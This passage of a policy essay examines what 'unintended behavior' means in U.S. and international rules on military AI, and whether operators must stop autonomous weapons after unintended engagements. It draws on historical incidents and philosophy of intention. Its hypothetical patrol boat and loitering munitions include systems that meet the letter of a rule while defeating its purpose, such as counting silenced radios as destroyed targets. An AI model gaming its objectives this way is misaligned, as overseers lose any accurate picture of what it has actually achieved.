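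The November 2023 version turned this around. States should now implement "appropriate safeguards" against failures, "such as" the ability to respond to unintended behavior, "for example by" disengaging or deactivating the system. Stopping the system has become an example within an example. A state could satisfy the new wording with a patrol boat that slows down and hands control to a person, even if nobody can switch it off remotely. The edit also added something, because the phrase now sits in a sentence about failures, which suggests that unintended behavior is one kind of failure or at least a symptom of one. (Whether either version obliges anyone to stop a weapon is a separate question.)

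The nearest thing to an official explanation is a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks advised the Army on the law of war. They do not discuss the change from February, but two of their points would account for it. They say that the clause applies to all military AI, including payroll and recruiting software, and that safeguards should be stricter where the possible consequences are more serious. Requiring an off switch for every system would not suit such a wide range of uses and risks. Their example of a safeguard is a self-destruct system on a space rocket, which goes well beyond deactivation.

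The drafters may also have loosened the wording to win support from other governments. NATO's 2021 principles on military AI had already treated disengagement and deactivation as examples of possible steps, so the looser wording was familiar to many of the governments the United States hoped would endorse the declaration. Eight months after the launch, the United States had not announced any endorsements, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. On November 1 the vice president announced 32 endorsements. The final text also lacks the February clause on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment". All this fits the diplomatic explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial.

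### Five readings and a patrol boat

None of these edits settled whose intention counts. There are at least five candidates, and a single incident can divide them.

Suppose an uncrewed, armed patrol boat is following a foreign frigate through a strait. Its operator, on shore, has ordered it to keep the frigate in camera view. The boat's specification requires it to stay at least 500 meters from other ships. Fog comes down, and the boat closes to 300 meters to keep the frigate in view. It did the same thing twice during trials, and the testers noted it but passed the boat. The government, which is in tense negotiations, wanted to watch the frigate without provoking anyone. The frigate's captain sees an armed boat coming out of the fog and points his guns at it.

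**The operator's command.** "Unintended behavior" could mean behavior that departs from the operator's orders. The boat kept the frigate in view as ordered, so on this reading its behavior was intended. The directive gives this reading some support, since it requires weapons to complete engagements within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". But operators of autonomous systems give few detailed orders. If a boat patrols for a week on one instruction, no order will cover most of what it does.

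"Unintended behavior" could mean behavior that departs from the designer's specification, as when the boat broke its 500-meter limit. The people who wrote the phrase mostly talked about it in this way. Hillis told the board's meeting that AI systems can get out of step with "the intent and goals of the designer", as Federal News Network reported, and Medin described a separate device to block whatever the software must never do. The principle requires the department to build AI that fulfills its "intended functions". Discussing the Declaration, Steene and Jenks say that the less well defined a system's use is, the more likely it is to produce outcomes nobody intended.

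Hillis, however, had a broader standard in mind than the written specification. He complained that AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules", and a system can get around a rule without breaking it. If the boat measured its 500 meters from the frigate's broadcast position, and that position was out of date, the boat could come within 300 meters of the frigate and still comply. Its behavior would match the specification but defeat its purpose, so on Hillis's view it would surely be unintended.

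**The behavior seen in testing.** On this reading, the boat's behavior was intended because it had closed to 300 meters in trials. The reading fits the reliability principle, which calls for testing within a system's defined uses. The Defense Innovation Board also wrote that it is crucial for systems to be governable when they move outside the domain for which they were built. Investigators can also consult test records. But this reading counts any fault that testers tolerated as intended, and harmless new behavior as unintended. There will be plenty of new behavior because, as the board conceded, it may be impossible to test every way in which several AI systems can interact.

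"Unintended behavior" could mean behavior that people did not expect. Commentators easily slip into this reading. CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security, summarized the principle as a fail-safe for when a system "acts unexpectedly". In the strait, the boat's approach startled the operator, who had not read the trial reports, but an engineer who had read them would have predicted it. An operator can notice surprise on the spot without consulting a specification, but surprise is a poor test of intention because engineers can fully expect a known bug that nobody wants. The board also observed that AI decision aids can give advice that looks unorthodox to people but works well, and it would be strange to switch off a system for that.

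**The state's wider purpose.** On this reading, the boat's behavior was unintended because the government wanted to avoid a provocation and the boat caused one. The best evidence for this reading is the deleted word "escalatory". An engineer can specify a distance in meters, but whether coming that close is escalatory depends on what the government is trying to achieve and how the other side reacts. If the government had sent the boat to intimidate the frigate, it would have wanted the same course at the same distance. This reading is hard to apply because governments often keep such purposes vague or secret, and the operator on shore may not know them.

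The designer reading has the best support, if it includes the purpose behind the specification. The evidence is not strong, because it is largely board members' remarks on a text the department then rewrote. The later versions also make the designer harder to distinguish from the state, since they hold the department, or the endorsing states, responsible for how the AI is built. If the state counts as the designer, its goals for the boat presumably include not starting a fight with the frigate, which brings the designer reading close to the purpose reading.

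### Three similar phrases

Both the principle and the Declaration mention "unintended consequences" in the same sentence as "unintended behavior." A behavior is something the system does, and a consequence is an effect in the world. Either can occur without the other. If the boat approaches the frigate in the fog and nobody notices, the behavior has no significant consequences. If the boat stays 500 meters away as designed, but the frigate turns sharply to avoid it and rams a fishing vessel, the collision is an unintended consequence of intended behavior. Steene and Jenks note that unintended consequences may even follow from lawful conduct.

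The two phrases also come with different remedies. The 2020 principle calls for the ability to "detect and avoid" unintended consequences, but it reserves disengagement and deactivation for unintended behavior. Taken literally, it does not require the ability to deactivate a system that behaves as intended but has unintended consequences. The board's original wording had the same gap. The purpose reading narrows the gap, because conduct that causes a crisis the state did not want would count as unintended behavior. The November 2023 Declaration also narrows it, by making its list of safeguards open-ended.

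The directive's reprogramming condition for fielding uses the phrase "unintended system behaviors", which probably means the same as the principle's wording. The remedy and its timing differ, however. Deactivation deals with the one boat beside the frigate and has to work within minutes. Reprogramming deals with the software on every boat of that type and may follow weeks later, since the Department of Defense includes "discovered" behaviors as well as "observed" ones. The condition also applies to autonomous weapons without AI if they need senior review.

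The directive's testing rules use a third phrase, "unanticipated emergent behavior". Behavior is emergent when it arises from the interaction of parts or systems, none of which would show it alone. For example, two patrol boats that each follow the frigate while keeping clear of the other boat might box the frigate in, although neither has been instructed to do so. The directive requires testers to analyze such behavior. If they decide it is useful, the developers can keep it. They may also decide only to tolerate it, in which case it is no longer unanticipated but may still be unintended.

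This third phrase is a further reason to doubt the expectation reading, because it shows that the directive's drafters had another word for "unexpected". The Defense Innovation Board had one too. The main volume of its *AI Principles* calls analysis of "unanticipated behavior" key to decisions about fielding new technology. The argument is limited because the directive copied the principle from another document, and its drafters may never have compared the two adjectives.

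### Where behavior and engagement part ways

An unintended engagement requires force, but much of what can go wrong with an armed system happens before that point. The patrol boat's approach is one example. Another is the use of fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to guide a weapon onto it. Crews tracked this way often treat it as the last step before an attack. In December 2018, Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of directing such a radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it, and the dispute damaged relations for years, although neither side had fired. If an autonomous ship directed its radar at an aircraft in this way against its designers' wishes, that would be unintended behavior but not an unintended engagement.

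"Unintended behavior" also covers some cases that "unintended engagement" misses, in which an engagement almost begins, like the Gettysburg's targeting of the third Super Hornet. If software had selected that jet by mistake and a sailor had stopped the engagement in time, "unintended behavior" would fit well. It fits less well when people make the mistake, because the principle concerns behavior that *systems* demonstrate.

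For the same reason, an unintended engagement may involve no unintended behavior. The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is the clearest case, because the Aegis system's data were correct and no plausible reading of "unintended behavior" covers what the system did. The British Tornado case is less clear, because the Patriot's misclassification of the jet was intended behavior if judged by the written specification, but not if judged by what the designers were trying to achieve.

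The difference also affects when an operator can act. An engagement has usually done its damage by the time anyone can call it unintended, though if it is one of a series, the operator may still be able to stop the rest. Unintended behavior can serve as a warning before any damage is done, for example when a boat ignores its minimum distance or a radar locks onto the wrong ship.

### Whether to leave it vague

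One practical argument for leaving "unintended behavior" vague is that it makes diplomatic agreement easier. Governments have argued for years in United Nations talks about what "lethal autonomous weapons" means without reaching agreement, and Just Security notes that definitions were still under discussion in 2025. The Declaration avoided this problem by openly accepting that states interpret "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" differently. Insisting on one meaning of "unintended behavior" would have given each of its 58 endorsers another reason to hesitate.

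A single definition would also have to work for a payroll program, a torpedo and a system that sorts satellite images. In a 2016 statement at the United Nations, the United States gave a similar reason for deliberately leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, saying that the right level changes with the weapon's environment.

A better argument comes from Hillis's worry about tricky ways around the rules. A definition would probably list the kinds of conduct that count, but engineers can only list what they have thought of, and the clause is most valuable for failures that nobody thought of. If "unintended behavior" meant only breaching a written limit, the clause would not cover a system that found a way around the limit, even when someone most needed to stop it.

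But an undefined trigger is hard to build. The directive instructs the Pentagon's chief AI officer and its research undersecretary to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the Ethical Principles, and nobody can test whether a boat stops on unintended behavior without first deciding what that is. The problem is worst for the automatic shutdown the board wanted. A person can act on a sense that something is wrong, but Medin's separate processor needs a condition it can compute, such as a distance or a boundary. The programmer who writes that condition defines unintended behavior for that system only, perhaps without telling anyone.

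The phrase's vagueness is also convenient for a government after an incident. The state that owns the patrol boat could cite the 500-meter rule and tell its neighbor that the approach in the fog was unintended. It could also tell its own legislature that the boat had followed orders and performed as it had in trials. Both statements would be true. Just Security warns that countries that mean different things by the same words will struggle even to agree on what is happening, and a frigate captain deciding whether to fire on a robot boat has little time to find out which meaning applies.

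The comparison with "appropriate levels of human judgment" also fails on one point. Readers can see that "appropriate" leaves a matter of degree to the people on the spot, whereas "unintended" looks like a question of fact even though it doesn't specify whose intention matters. The arguments from diplomacy, variety and unforeseen failures are all good reasons not to list the behaviors that count, but only the diplomatic one is much of a reason not to name the person or institution whose intention matters. Even that argument doesn't apply to the Pentagon's own principle, which no foreign government had to agree to.

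## Whether an unintended event creates a duty to stop the weapon

The official texts on autonomous weapons require the Pentagon to build weapons that someone can stop, but they rarely specify when anyone must stop one.

### The ability to stop

If an operator watches an armed drone leave its assigned area and doesn't use a working off switch, the Pentagon has still complied with the governability principle, which only requires it to engineer AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate" such a drone. The Political Declaration is weaker still, because its final version presents deactivation as just one example of a safeguard.

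The directive's own provisions mostly work the same way. The Department of Defense requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to have an interface with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A manual that explained how to switch those functions off but never said when to do so would meet this requirement.

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires a design that lets operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon without this ability is not operator-supervised, so its makers cannot use the exemption from senior review that covers supervised defensive weapons. But an operator who could end an engagement and lets the damage become unacceptable has not broken any rule in the definition. The wording also implies that some damage is acceptable, so even a duty based on it would not necessarily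 begin with the first mistaken shot.

The directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care". An operator who ignores a gun that is firing at the wrong things is surely careless, just as a driver who fails to brake for a child is careless even on a road without traffic lights. This gives some support to the argument that the ability to stop a weapon implies a duty to stop it, because otherwise there would be little point in having an off switch. But care depends on the whole situation, and leaving the weapon on is sometimes the careful choice.

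The same sentence also requires people to follow the weapon system safety rules and the rules of engagement, which can be much stricter. The safety rules for a particular gun, or the rules of engagement for a particular operation, could require the crew to shut the gun down after any mistaken shot. The directive does not require anyone to write such a rule, and outsiders often cannot check whether one exists because rules of engagement are usually classified.

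### The rule to terminate or ask

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) is the directive's closest provision to a mandatory stop. It requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within limits of time, area and other constraints consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

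Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to find and attack air-defense radars inside a ten-kilometer square for 40 minutes. In the 39th minute it starts toward a radar on a truck, but the truck drives off and the munition can no longer reach it before the 40 minutes are up. The munition must break off the attack unless an operator approves continuing.

The same munition shows that the rule is only loosely connected to unintended engagements. If the munition dives onto an airport's weather radar in the tenth minute, inside the square, the rule does not stop it, because the attack is within the time and area limits even though nobody meant to target that radar. If it is about to hit the right enemy radar in the 41st minute, it must stop or ask, although the commander would have welcomed the strike.

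A broader reading would narrow this gap. If the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" include a limit on targets, such as "military radars only", the dive onto the weather radar would breach that limit. But the munition attacked the weather radar because its software had classified it as a military one, so the software would not detect the breach. The same problem arises if an enemy feeds the munition false satellite signals and it leaves the square while its computed position is still inside. The rule can only stop a weapon that detects its own breach. It also applies only while an engagement is under way, so it cannot help once the warhead has gone off.

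Just Security's example of the scattered tanks raises a similar difficulty. The drone swarm arrives on time and in the right area, but the formation that the operator selected no longer exists. According to the essay, letting the drones hunt the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. The rule would require stopping them only if the commander had made an intact formation one of the constraints.

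The 2023 edition made this rule stricter in two ways. First, it added area and other parameters to the Department of Defense's 2012 text, in which time was the only constraint. Human Rights Watch welcomed this addition, though it disliked much of the new edition. Second, in an edit that attracted less attention, it required weapons to "obtain" operator input before continuing, where the 2012 text had required them only to "seek" it. Under the 2012 wording, a munition with a jammed radio could seek input, receive no answer, and arguably continue. Under the current wording, it has to terminate the engagement because it cannot obtain input.

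Human Rights Watch also noticed that the new edition replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will", which suggests a prediction. A Pentagon official answered that the department's style guide forbids "shall". This is plausible, and the change hardly affects this rule because the 2012 policy paragraph already used "will". A more substantial change is that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met the standard and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Read literally, though, the weaker phrase applies only to the requirement to finish within the limits. The requirement to terminate or ask is now in a separate sentence without that qualification.

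The rule covers all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons within the directive's scope, including the defensive guns that are exempt from senior review. It also covers weapons that skip that review under an emergency waiver, although it is possible that no senior official has verified that these weapons will terminate an engagement or seek operator input.

However, the rule's grammatical subject is "the systems", and a machine cannot owe a duty. In practice, then, the only provision that comes close to ordering a stop is a design standard. If the munition flies on in the 41st minute, only the people who designed, tested or approved it can have breached the rule. The operator who watched it fly on is again subject only to the general requirement of care.

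### Two Senate bills

Congress has considered turning some of this into law, but the drafts also concern the ability to stop a weapon. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, would require human operators to "retain a means" of disengaging or deactivating systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior", but it does not require them to use it. The word "illegal" is new and would cover a system that does what its owners want when that is unlawful.

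The bill also restates the terminate-or-ask rule and may accidentally weaken it. Reviewers would have to verify *either* that the weapon's design keeps engagements within the intended limits *or*, if it does not, that the weapon will terminate or ask. The directive requires a weapon that is designed to stay within its limits to stop if a fault makes it overrun them, but the bill would not require anyone to verify that it stops.

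Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 4, would require mechanisms for ending a weapon's use of force, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The bill would require a report when a weapon behaves in an unintended way or when an autonomous system selects a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

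The Coons-Reed bill exempts operator-supervised interceptors from its main requirements, including the requirement to retain a means to deactivate them. Kelly's bill protects the development and use of supervised systems that intercept incoming threats. According to Liang, the defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June largely follows the Coons-Reed text and adds substantial parts of Kelly's.

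### Canceling an attack under the law of war

The directive requires operators to obey the law of war, which contains a duty to stop. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if it becomes apparent that the attack may be expected to break the proportionality rule by causing excessive civilian harm.

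The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the article does not bind American forces as treaty law. Rule 19 in the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law (the rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty) is slightly softer, requiring each party to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. The American government has disputed some of the study's methods and conclusions, and it sets out its own position in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. The manual treats canceling or suspending an attack in response to new information as one of the precautions that attackers should take when feasible. It allows commanders to consider the mission and the risk to their own forces when judging what is feasible.

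These differences matter most when the concern is excessive harm, and less when a target turns out to be civilian, because the manual also prohibits attacks directed at civilians. An operator who learns that the targeted truck is full of refugees, and who can still divert the missile, may not let it continue just because diverting it would be inconvenient.

This duty overlaps only partly with unintended engagement. It can arise when nothing unintended has happened. If a commander orders a strike on a barracks and the video feed then shows that the enemy has turned the building into a hospital, the crew must call off the attack even though it is going as planned. Many unintended engagements also do not trigger the duty, because it protects civilians and others whom the law shields from attack and does not generally govern mistakes against a force's own troops. If the crew of the Gettysburg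 had realized in time that their contact was a Super Hornet, their orders and common sense, rather than this duty, would have given them every reason to stop.

The duty also applies to an attack, not to a weapon. Suppose a ship's automatic gun begins to engage an airliner during a missile raid. Once the crew realizes the target is an airliner, they must end that engagement, but the law does not require them to shut down the gun if ending the engagement is enough to spare the airliner.

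An unintended event requires deactivation in two situations. The first is when switching off the weapon is the only way to end an unlawful attack. The second arises under a separate rule, which prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. If the event shows that a gun's automatic mode cannot distinguish airliners from missiles, and airliners are flying nearby, leaving the gun in that mode may itself be unlawful.

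An aircrew may have only seconds in which to stop a weapon. On April 12, 1999, during NATO's Kosovo campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircrew attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge when the bomb was seconds from impact, too late for the weapons officer to steer it away. He then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train as well. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended against investigating the attack. Its members agreed that the first bomb did not warrant an investigation but were divided over whether using the second was reckless.

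The first bomb caused what the directive would call an unintended engagement, or at least a disaster that the crew did not want. The officer could do nothing about it. The legal dispute concerned the second bomb because he had seen the train by then.

### Apparent to whom

With an autonomous weapon, there may be no such officer. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive requires human judgment but not a human in the loop. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. If a target changes after that, there may be only a sensor to detect it.

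Article 57 does not specify to whom a fact must become apparent. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol applies the rule mainly to the people carrying out the attack, and the drafters in the 1970s presumably had pilots and gunners in mind. According to the Pentagon's manual, the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not on weapons. But even if the fact must be apparent to a person, that could mean several things.

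Consider a munition that is 20 seconds from hitting a truck. The truck is really an ambulance.

- In one version, the munition's camera has recorded a red cross on the roof, but its software only compares shapes and has classified the vehicle as a military truck.
- In another, the software has calculated that the vehicle is probably an ambulance, but the engineers never connected that output to the guidance system or to the operator's screen.
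- Or the software has sent a warning, but an operator who is supervising 30 munitions has not opened it.

If a fact counts as apparent only when a person notices it, there is no duty to cancel in any of these cases, and a military would benefit from telling its operators as little as possible. If everything the machine records counts as apparent, the duty arises in all of them. In the first case, people would then have to act on a picture that nobody has seen and that the software cannot interpret. A force would also take on more duties whenever it bought better cameras.

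The most defensible position, which lies between these, is that a fact is apparent if the people responsible for the attack know it, or would know it if they paid reasonable attention to the information in front of them. That covers the unopened warning, unless the operator had more warnings than a reasonable person could keep up with. It does not cover the other two cases.

Even this standard can be lenient toward the people in charge, because information on a screen in the same room may not be apparent to the person who gives the order. The Vincennes's own system had tracked the Iranian airliner correctly, but the Pentagon judged the captain by what his crew told him.

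The people who built and launched the munition still bear responsibility in the other cases. Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. A commander who releases a weapon that nobody will watch knows in advance that no one will be able to notice a red cross. The commander must therefore protect civilians in some other way, for instance by choosing an empty stretch of desert, allowing only a short search, or using software that breaks off the attack when it detects a protected emblem. The Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons similarly called for limits on their duration and area of use, and for supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate them in time.

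The duty to cancel thus partly becomes a duty to prepare, which the terminate-or-ask rule helps to fulfil. But the rule gives much cruder protection. A time limit reduces the chance that an ambulance drives into the area while the weapon is active, but it does not protect an ambulance that arrives in the first minute.

### The argument for a strict duty

Someone dissatisfied with this patchwork might propose a simple rule that any unintended engagement obliges whoever is in charge to stop the weapon, and might defend it as follows.

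1. A weapon has caused an unintended engagement.
2. A weapon that has done this once is more likely to do it again than people previously had reason to think, at least until someone finds the cause.
3. Anyone who knows about the engagement and leaves the weapon running therefore knowingly accepts a raised risk of further attacks that nobody intends.
4. Nobody may accept such a risk if stopping the weapon would remove it.
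5. Someone is able to stop the weapon, as American policy requires.
6. So someone must stop it.

The second premise is often true, but it depends on the cause of the event and on what people already knew about the weapon. If an enemy decoy fooled the weapon, another decoy will probably fool it again. If a tired operator typed in the wrong coordinates, the weapon is as reliable as it was the day before, and the operator should stop instead. People learn much less from one mistake by a weapon with a long and nearly perfect record in realistic conditions than from one mistake by a weapon on its first deployment.

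The fifth premise is not always true either. An operator may have lost contact with the weapon, and a missile may have no way of receiving a recall order. This weakens the argument only a little, because the argument does not apply where nobody can act.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because stopping a weapon can expose people to other dangers. Suppose eight missiles are approaching a ship, and its automatic gun has just fired at a friendly helicopter with a crew of four. The ship's crew expects one missile to get through if the gun stays on and four if it is switched off. If each hit kills 20 sailors on average, switching off the gun leads to 60 more expected deaths. Even if the gun were certain to shoot down another such helicopter before the raid ended, leaving it on would add only four deaths.

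On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots are known to have shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people in total. Two wars are far too small a sample for estimating risks, but they show that a defensive weapon's failure to fire can cause more harm than its firing at the wrong target.

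The Dhahran case also gives a reason to turn such weapons off at times. The Government Accountability Office traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer would have taken about a minute and cleared the error. A brief shutdown at a quiet moment might have saved those soldiers, although a shutdown as the Scud approached would not have helped them.

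The directive partly supports the objection, because its sentence on minimizing failure rejects the idea of "never engaging targets". A department that accepts some unintended engagements in order to have the weapons can hardly require its crews to shut a weapon down after each one. Human Rights Watch criticizes the sentence, arguing that never engaging targets may be exactly right for weapons that target people or that operate without meaningful human control. But that is an argument for banning those weapons from the start, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

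The sentence is also limited to how much risk the department will accept when it designs and approves weapons. An unintended engagement may be evidence that the estimate of that risk was wrong. A hospital that uses a drug with a known, rare side effect can, without contradicting itself, suspend the drug when three patients in a row develop it. Similarly, a commander can accept a small risk of mistaken attacks and still stop the weapon on learning that the risk is larger than estimated.

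A defender of the strict rule might also object to comparing the deaths. The enemy would kill the sailors, while the ship's own gun would kill the helicopter crew, and many people think killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. The objection has limited force here, since the captain is responsible for protecting both crews and both have accepted the risks of military service. It is much stronger when the likely victims are civilians. The law lets attackers cause some incidental harm to civilians, but it does not let a captain keep firing at airliners just because more people would die if the ship stopped.

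A weaker duty remains. After an unintended engagement, whoever is in charge should stop the weapon unless they can identify particular people or a particular task that stopping it would endanger. Identifying them is easy for the ship's gun during the raid, but much harder ten minutes after the last missile has fallen. It may be impossible for a loitering munition searching for targets far from friendly troops, because stopping it usually means a delayed attack and one lost drone.

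Intermediate steps also reduce the conflict. The crew can break off the mistaken engagement, block the gun from firing in the helicopter's sector, or switch it to a mode in which a person approves each shot. A crew that leaves the weapon fully automatic needs a good reason for rejecting each of these steps. None of the official texts states this weaker duty to restrict the weapon rather than deactivate it, although "appropriate care" could reasonably include it. A commander could also set a limit in advance, such as a number of mistaken engagements after which the crew must stop the weapon.

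### One weapon, one mission or every weapon of the type

The directive also does not specify how much to stop. It requires monitoring to identify when a weapon needs more testing to ensure it remains safe from unintended engagements, and it requires a new senior review when a variant differs substantially from what officials approved. Neither provision suspends a weapon while investigators find out what went wrong. The Coons-Reed bill would make each approval valid for three years and has no provision for suspending an approval after an accident.

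How many weapons it makes sense to stop depends on how many share the cause. If a bent fin sent one munition off course, stopping that munition is enough. If a headquarters sent a swarm the wrong target description, every drone on that mission is dangerous even though each is working properly, but drones of the same model elsewhere are unaffected. If the error is in software that every copy runs, every copy may make the same mistake. The fault in the Gettysburg's identification equipment was also fleet-wide.

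Commanders usually have to decide whether to stop a weapon before they know the cause of the event, as with the Patriots in Iraq. The Army kept using them after the Tornado shootdown, and ten days later, on April 2, 2003, one of them shot down a Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Shutting down every Patriot after the first accident would have saved him but left troops without their main protection against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later credited Patriots with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

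A narrower response might have failed. If the Army had only told every battery to stop firing automatically at apparent anti-radiation missiles, it would have dealt with the error that killed the Tornado's crew, but not the one involving White's jet, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The broader problem in both accidents was that the Patriot could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. Requiring a person to confirm every missile classification would have addressed that problem, but it would have used up seconds that crews need in a real attack.

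A rule that automatically stopped every weapon of a type after one unintended engagement would also let an enemy who knew of the rule disarm a whole force by fooling a single weapon, perhaps with a decoy. This is a good reason not to make such a shutdown automatic or predictable, but a weaker reason to leave the weapons on, because a trick that has worked on one will probably work on the others.

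## Conduct that nobody foresaw but the parameters allowed

A commander who may have to deactivate a weapon after an unintended event must first decide whether one has occurred. This is hardest when the weapon stayed within every limit people set for it but still did something they did not foresee. One officer could argue that the weapon did only what it was authorized to do, while another could argue that nobody meant it to do that.

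The first officer asks whether the conduct was within the parameters, the limits that people set before use, such as target types, area and time. The second asks whether anyone foresaw the conduct, and neither asks whether the commander wanted the result.

### Five cases from one mission

At four in the morning, a commander sends autonomous loitering munitions across a river that her brigade will cross at six. The enemy artillery that could wreck the crossing depends on command vehicles that direct its fire by radio. She orders the vehicles silenced by six, within a square ten kilometers wide. The munitions' target profile is the characteristic pattern of the vehicles' radio transmissions, and the software counts a target as dealt with once its radio goes quiet. The software was trained in simulation and chooses its own routes and tactics.

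- Case A, the surprising route: a munition drops into a ravine, flies under a power line and destroys a command vehicle from behind. Nobody on the staff had imagined such an approach.
- Case B, the ambulance: an enemy ambulance carries the same model of radio as the command vehicles, which nobody on the commander's side knew. A munition destroys it.
- Case C, the boundary: a command vehicle drives 200 meters out of the square. A munition follows and destroys it.
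- Case D, the predicted error: in trials, 2 percent of attacks hit farm equipment whose radios happened to match the signature. The commander knew the figure and accepted it. A munition destroys an unattended irrigation pump.
- Case E, the quiet radios: enemy crews switch off their radios whenever they see a drone. The munitions circle in plain view without attacking, every radio goes quiet, and the software counts every vehicle as dealt with. Soon after six the munitions run out of fuel, the crews switch their radios back on, and the artillery shells the crossing.

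| Case | Did anyone foresee it? | Was it inside the parameters? | Did the commander want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | No | Probably |
| D | The kind of error, but not this pump | Yes | No, though she accepted the risk |
| E | No | Yes | No |

Cases A, B and E have the same answers in the first two columns, so a test based only on foresight and parameters cannot distinguish them. Yet the commander would be delighted by A and appalled by B and E.

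### "It was authorized, so it was intended"

Written out in full, the first officer's argument is:

1. The commander approved the parameters.
2. The weapon stayed inside them.
3. Whoever approves a set of parameters authorizes everything inside it.
4. Whoever authorizes something intends it.
5. So the commander intended what the weapon did.

This makes the ambulance an intended target. The argument has some appeal, because nobody chooses the individual targets of an autonomous weapon, and the parameters are often the clearest record of what the commander wanted. A commander who could disown any awkward result would also have a reason to set the limits as wide as possible. Just Security raises a related worry about its drone swarm hunting scattered tanks, saying it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm broke the law of war.

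People often authorize things they don't intend. A manager who lets her staff spend up to $500 without asking has authorized them to buy an aquarium for the office, even though she never intended them to and may be annoyed if they do.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) explains what has gone wrong. She argued that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. In her example, a man pumps water into a house's tank after somebody has poisoned the water. Pumping the water and poisoning the household are the same action, but if he doesn't know about the poison, he is doing only the first intentionally. Similarly, the commander in case B intended to attack whatever transmitted that signature, and the ambulance transmitted it, but it doesn't follow that she intended to attack an ambulance.

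In another of Anscombe's examples, which applies even more directly to parameters, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Parameters are instructions to the munition, like the shopping list, but they are also a record of what the commander wanted. In case B, the munition followed the parameters exactly, but they were a mistaken record of what the commander wanted. The argument from authorization rests only on whether the weapon followed its parameters and leaves out whether those parameters matched what the commander wanted.

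Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), offers a way to check whether someone intended a result. He treats intentions as plans, usually incomplete, that people fill in as they go. They look for means to carry out the plan, rule out options that conflict with it, and adjust when things go off course. He compares two bomber pilots who both expect to kill the children in a school next to a munitions factory. One wants to destroy the factory, and the other wants to kill the children to terrorize the enemy. If the enemy might evacuate the school, only the second pilot has to plan around that.

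The same check works for the river crossing. If the ambulance had driven off before the attack, the commander's staff would not have gone looking for it, as they would have for a command vehicle. So the command vehicles were part of her plan and the ambulance was not.

The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense, leads to a similar result for case D. It permits an act with a bad effect if the act is otherwise acceptable, the person intends the bad effect neither as an end nor as a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. The doctrine depends on a difference between accepting a harm and intending it. The commander accepted that her munitions might hit some pumps, but destroying a pump did not help the crossing, and she would have preferred to hit none. Someone who doubts that this difference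 matters morally can still agree that she did not intend to destroy the pump.

The wording of the Pentagon's directive also counts against the argument. It calls people who interfere with a weapon without permission "unauthorized parties" in the same sentences that mention unintended engagements, so the drafters evidently knew the difference between "unauthorized" and "unintended". The directive also requires combatant commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. If a munition has been tested only over open farmland, a commander can't properly authorize it to attack everything in a city just by drawing the square around that city. So even the claim that approving parameters authorizes everything inside them is too strong.

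The worry that commanders will disown results is reasonable, but people can be responsible for things they did not intend. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is to blame despite not meaning to. In case B, an investigator can call the strike unintended and still ask whether the commander should have found out which other vehicles used that radio. Calling the strike intended could also do practical harm. The Pentagon's governability principle concerns systems that show *unintended* behavior, so staff who recorded the strike on the ambulance as intended would have no reason under that principle to switch the system off, and other ambulances would remain in danger.

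### "It was unforeseen, so it was unintended"

The second officer makes the opposite mistake:

1. Nobody foresaw what the weapon did.
2. Nobody can intend what they do not foresee.
3. Whatever nobody intended is unintended.
4. So what the weapon did was unintended.

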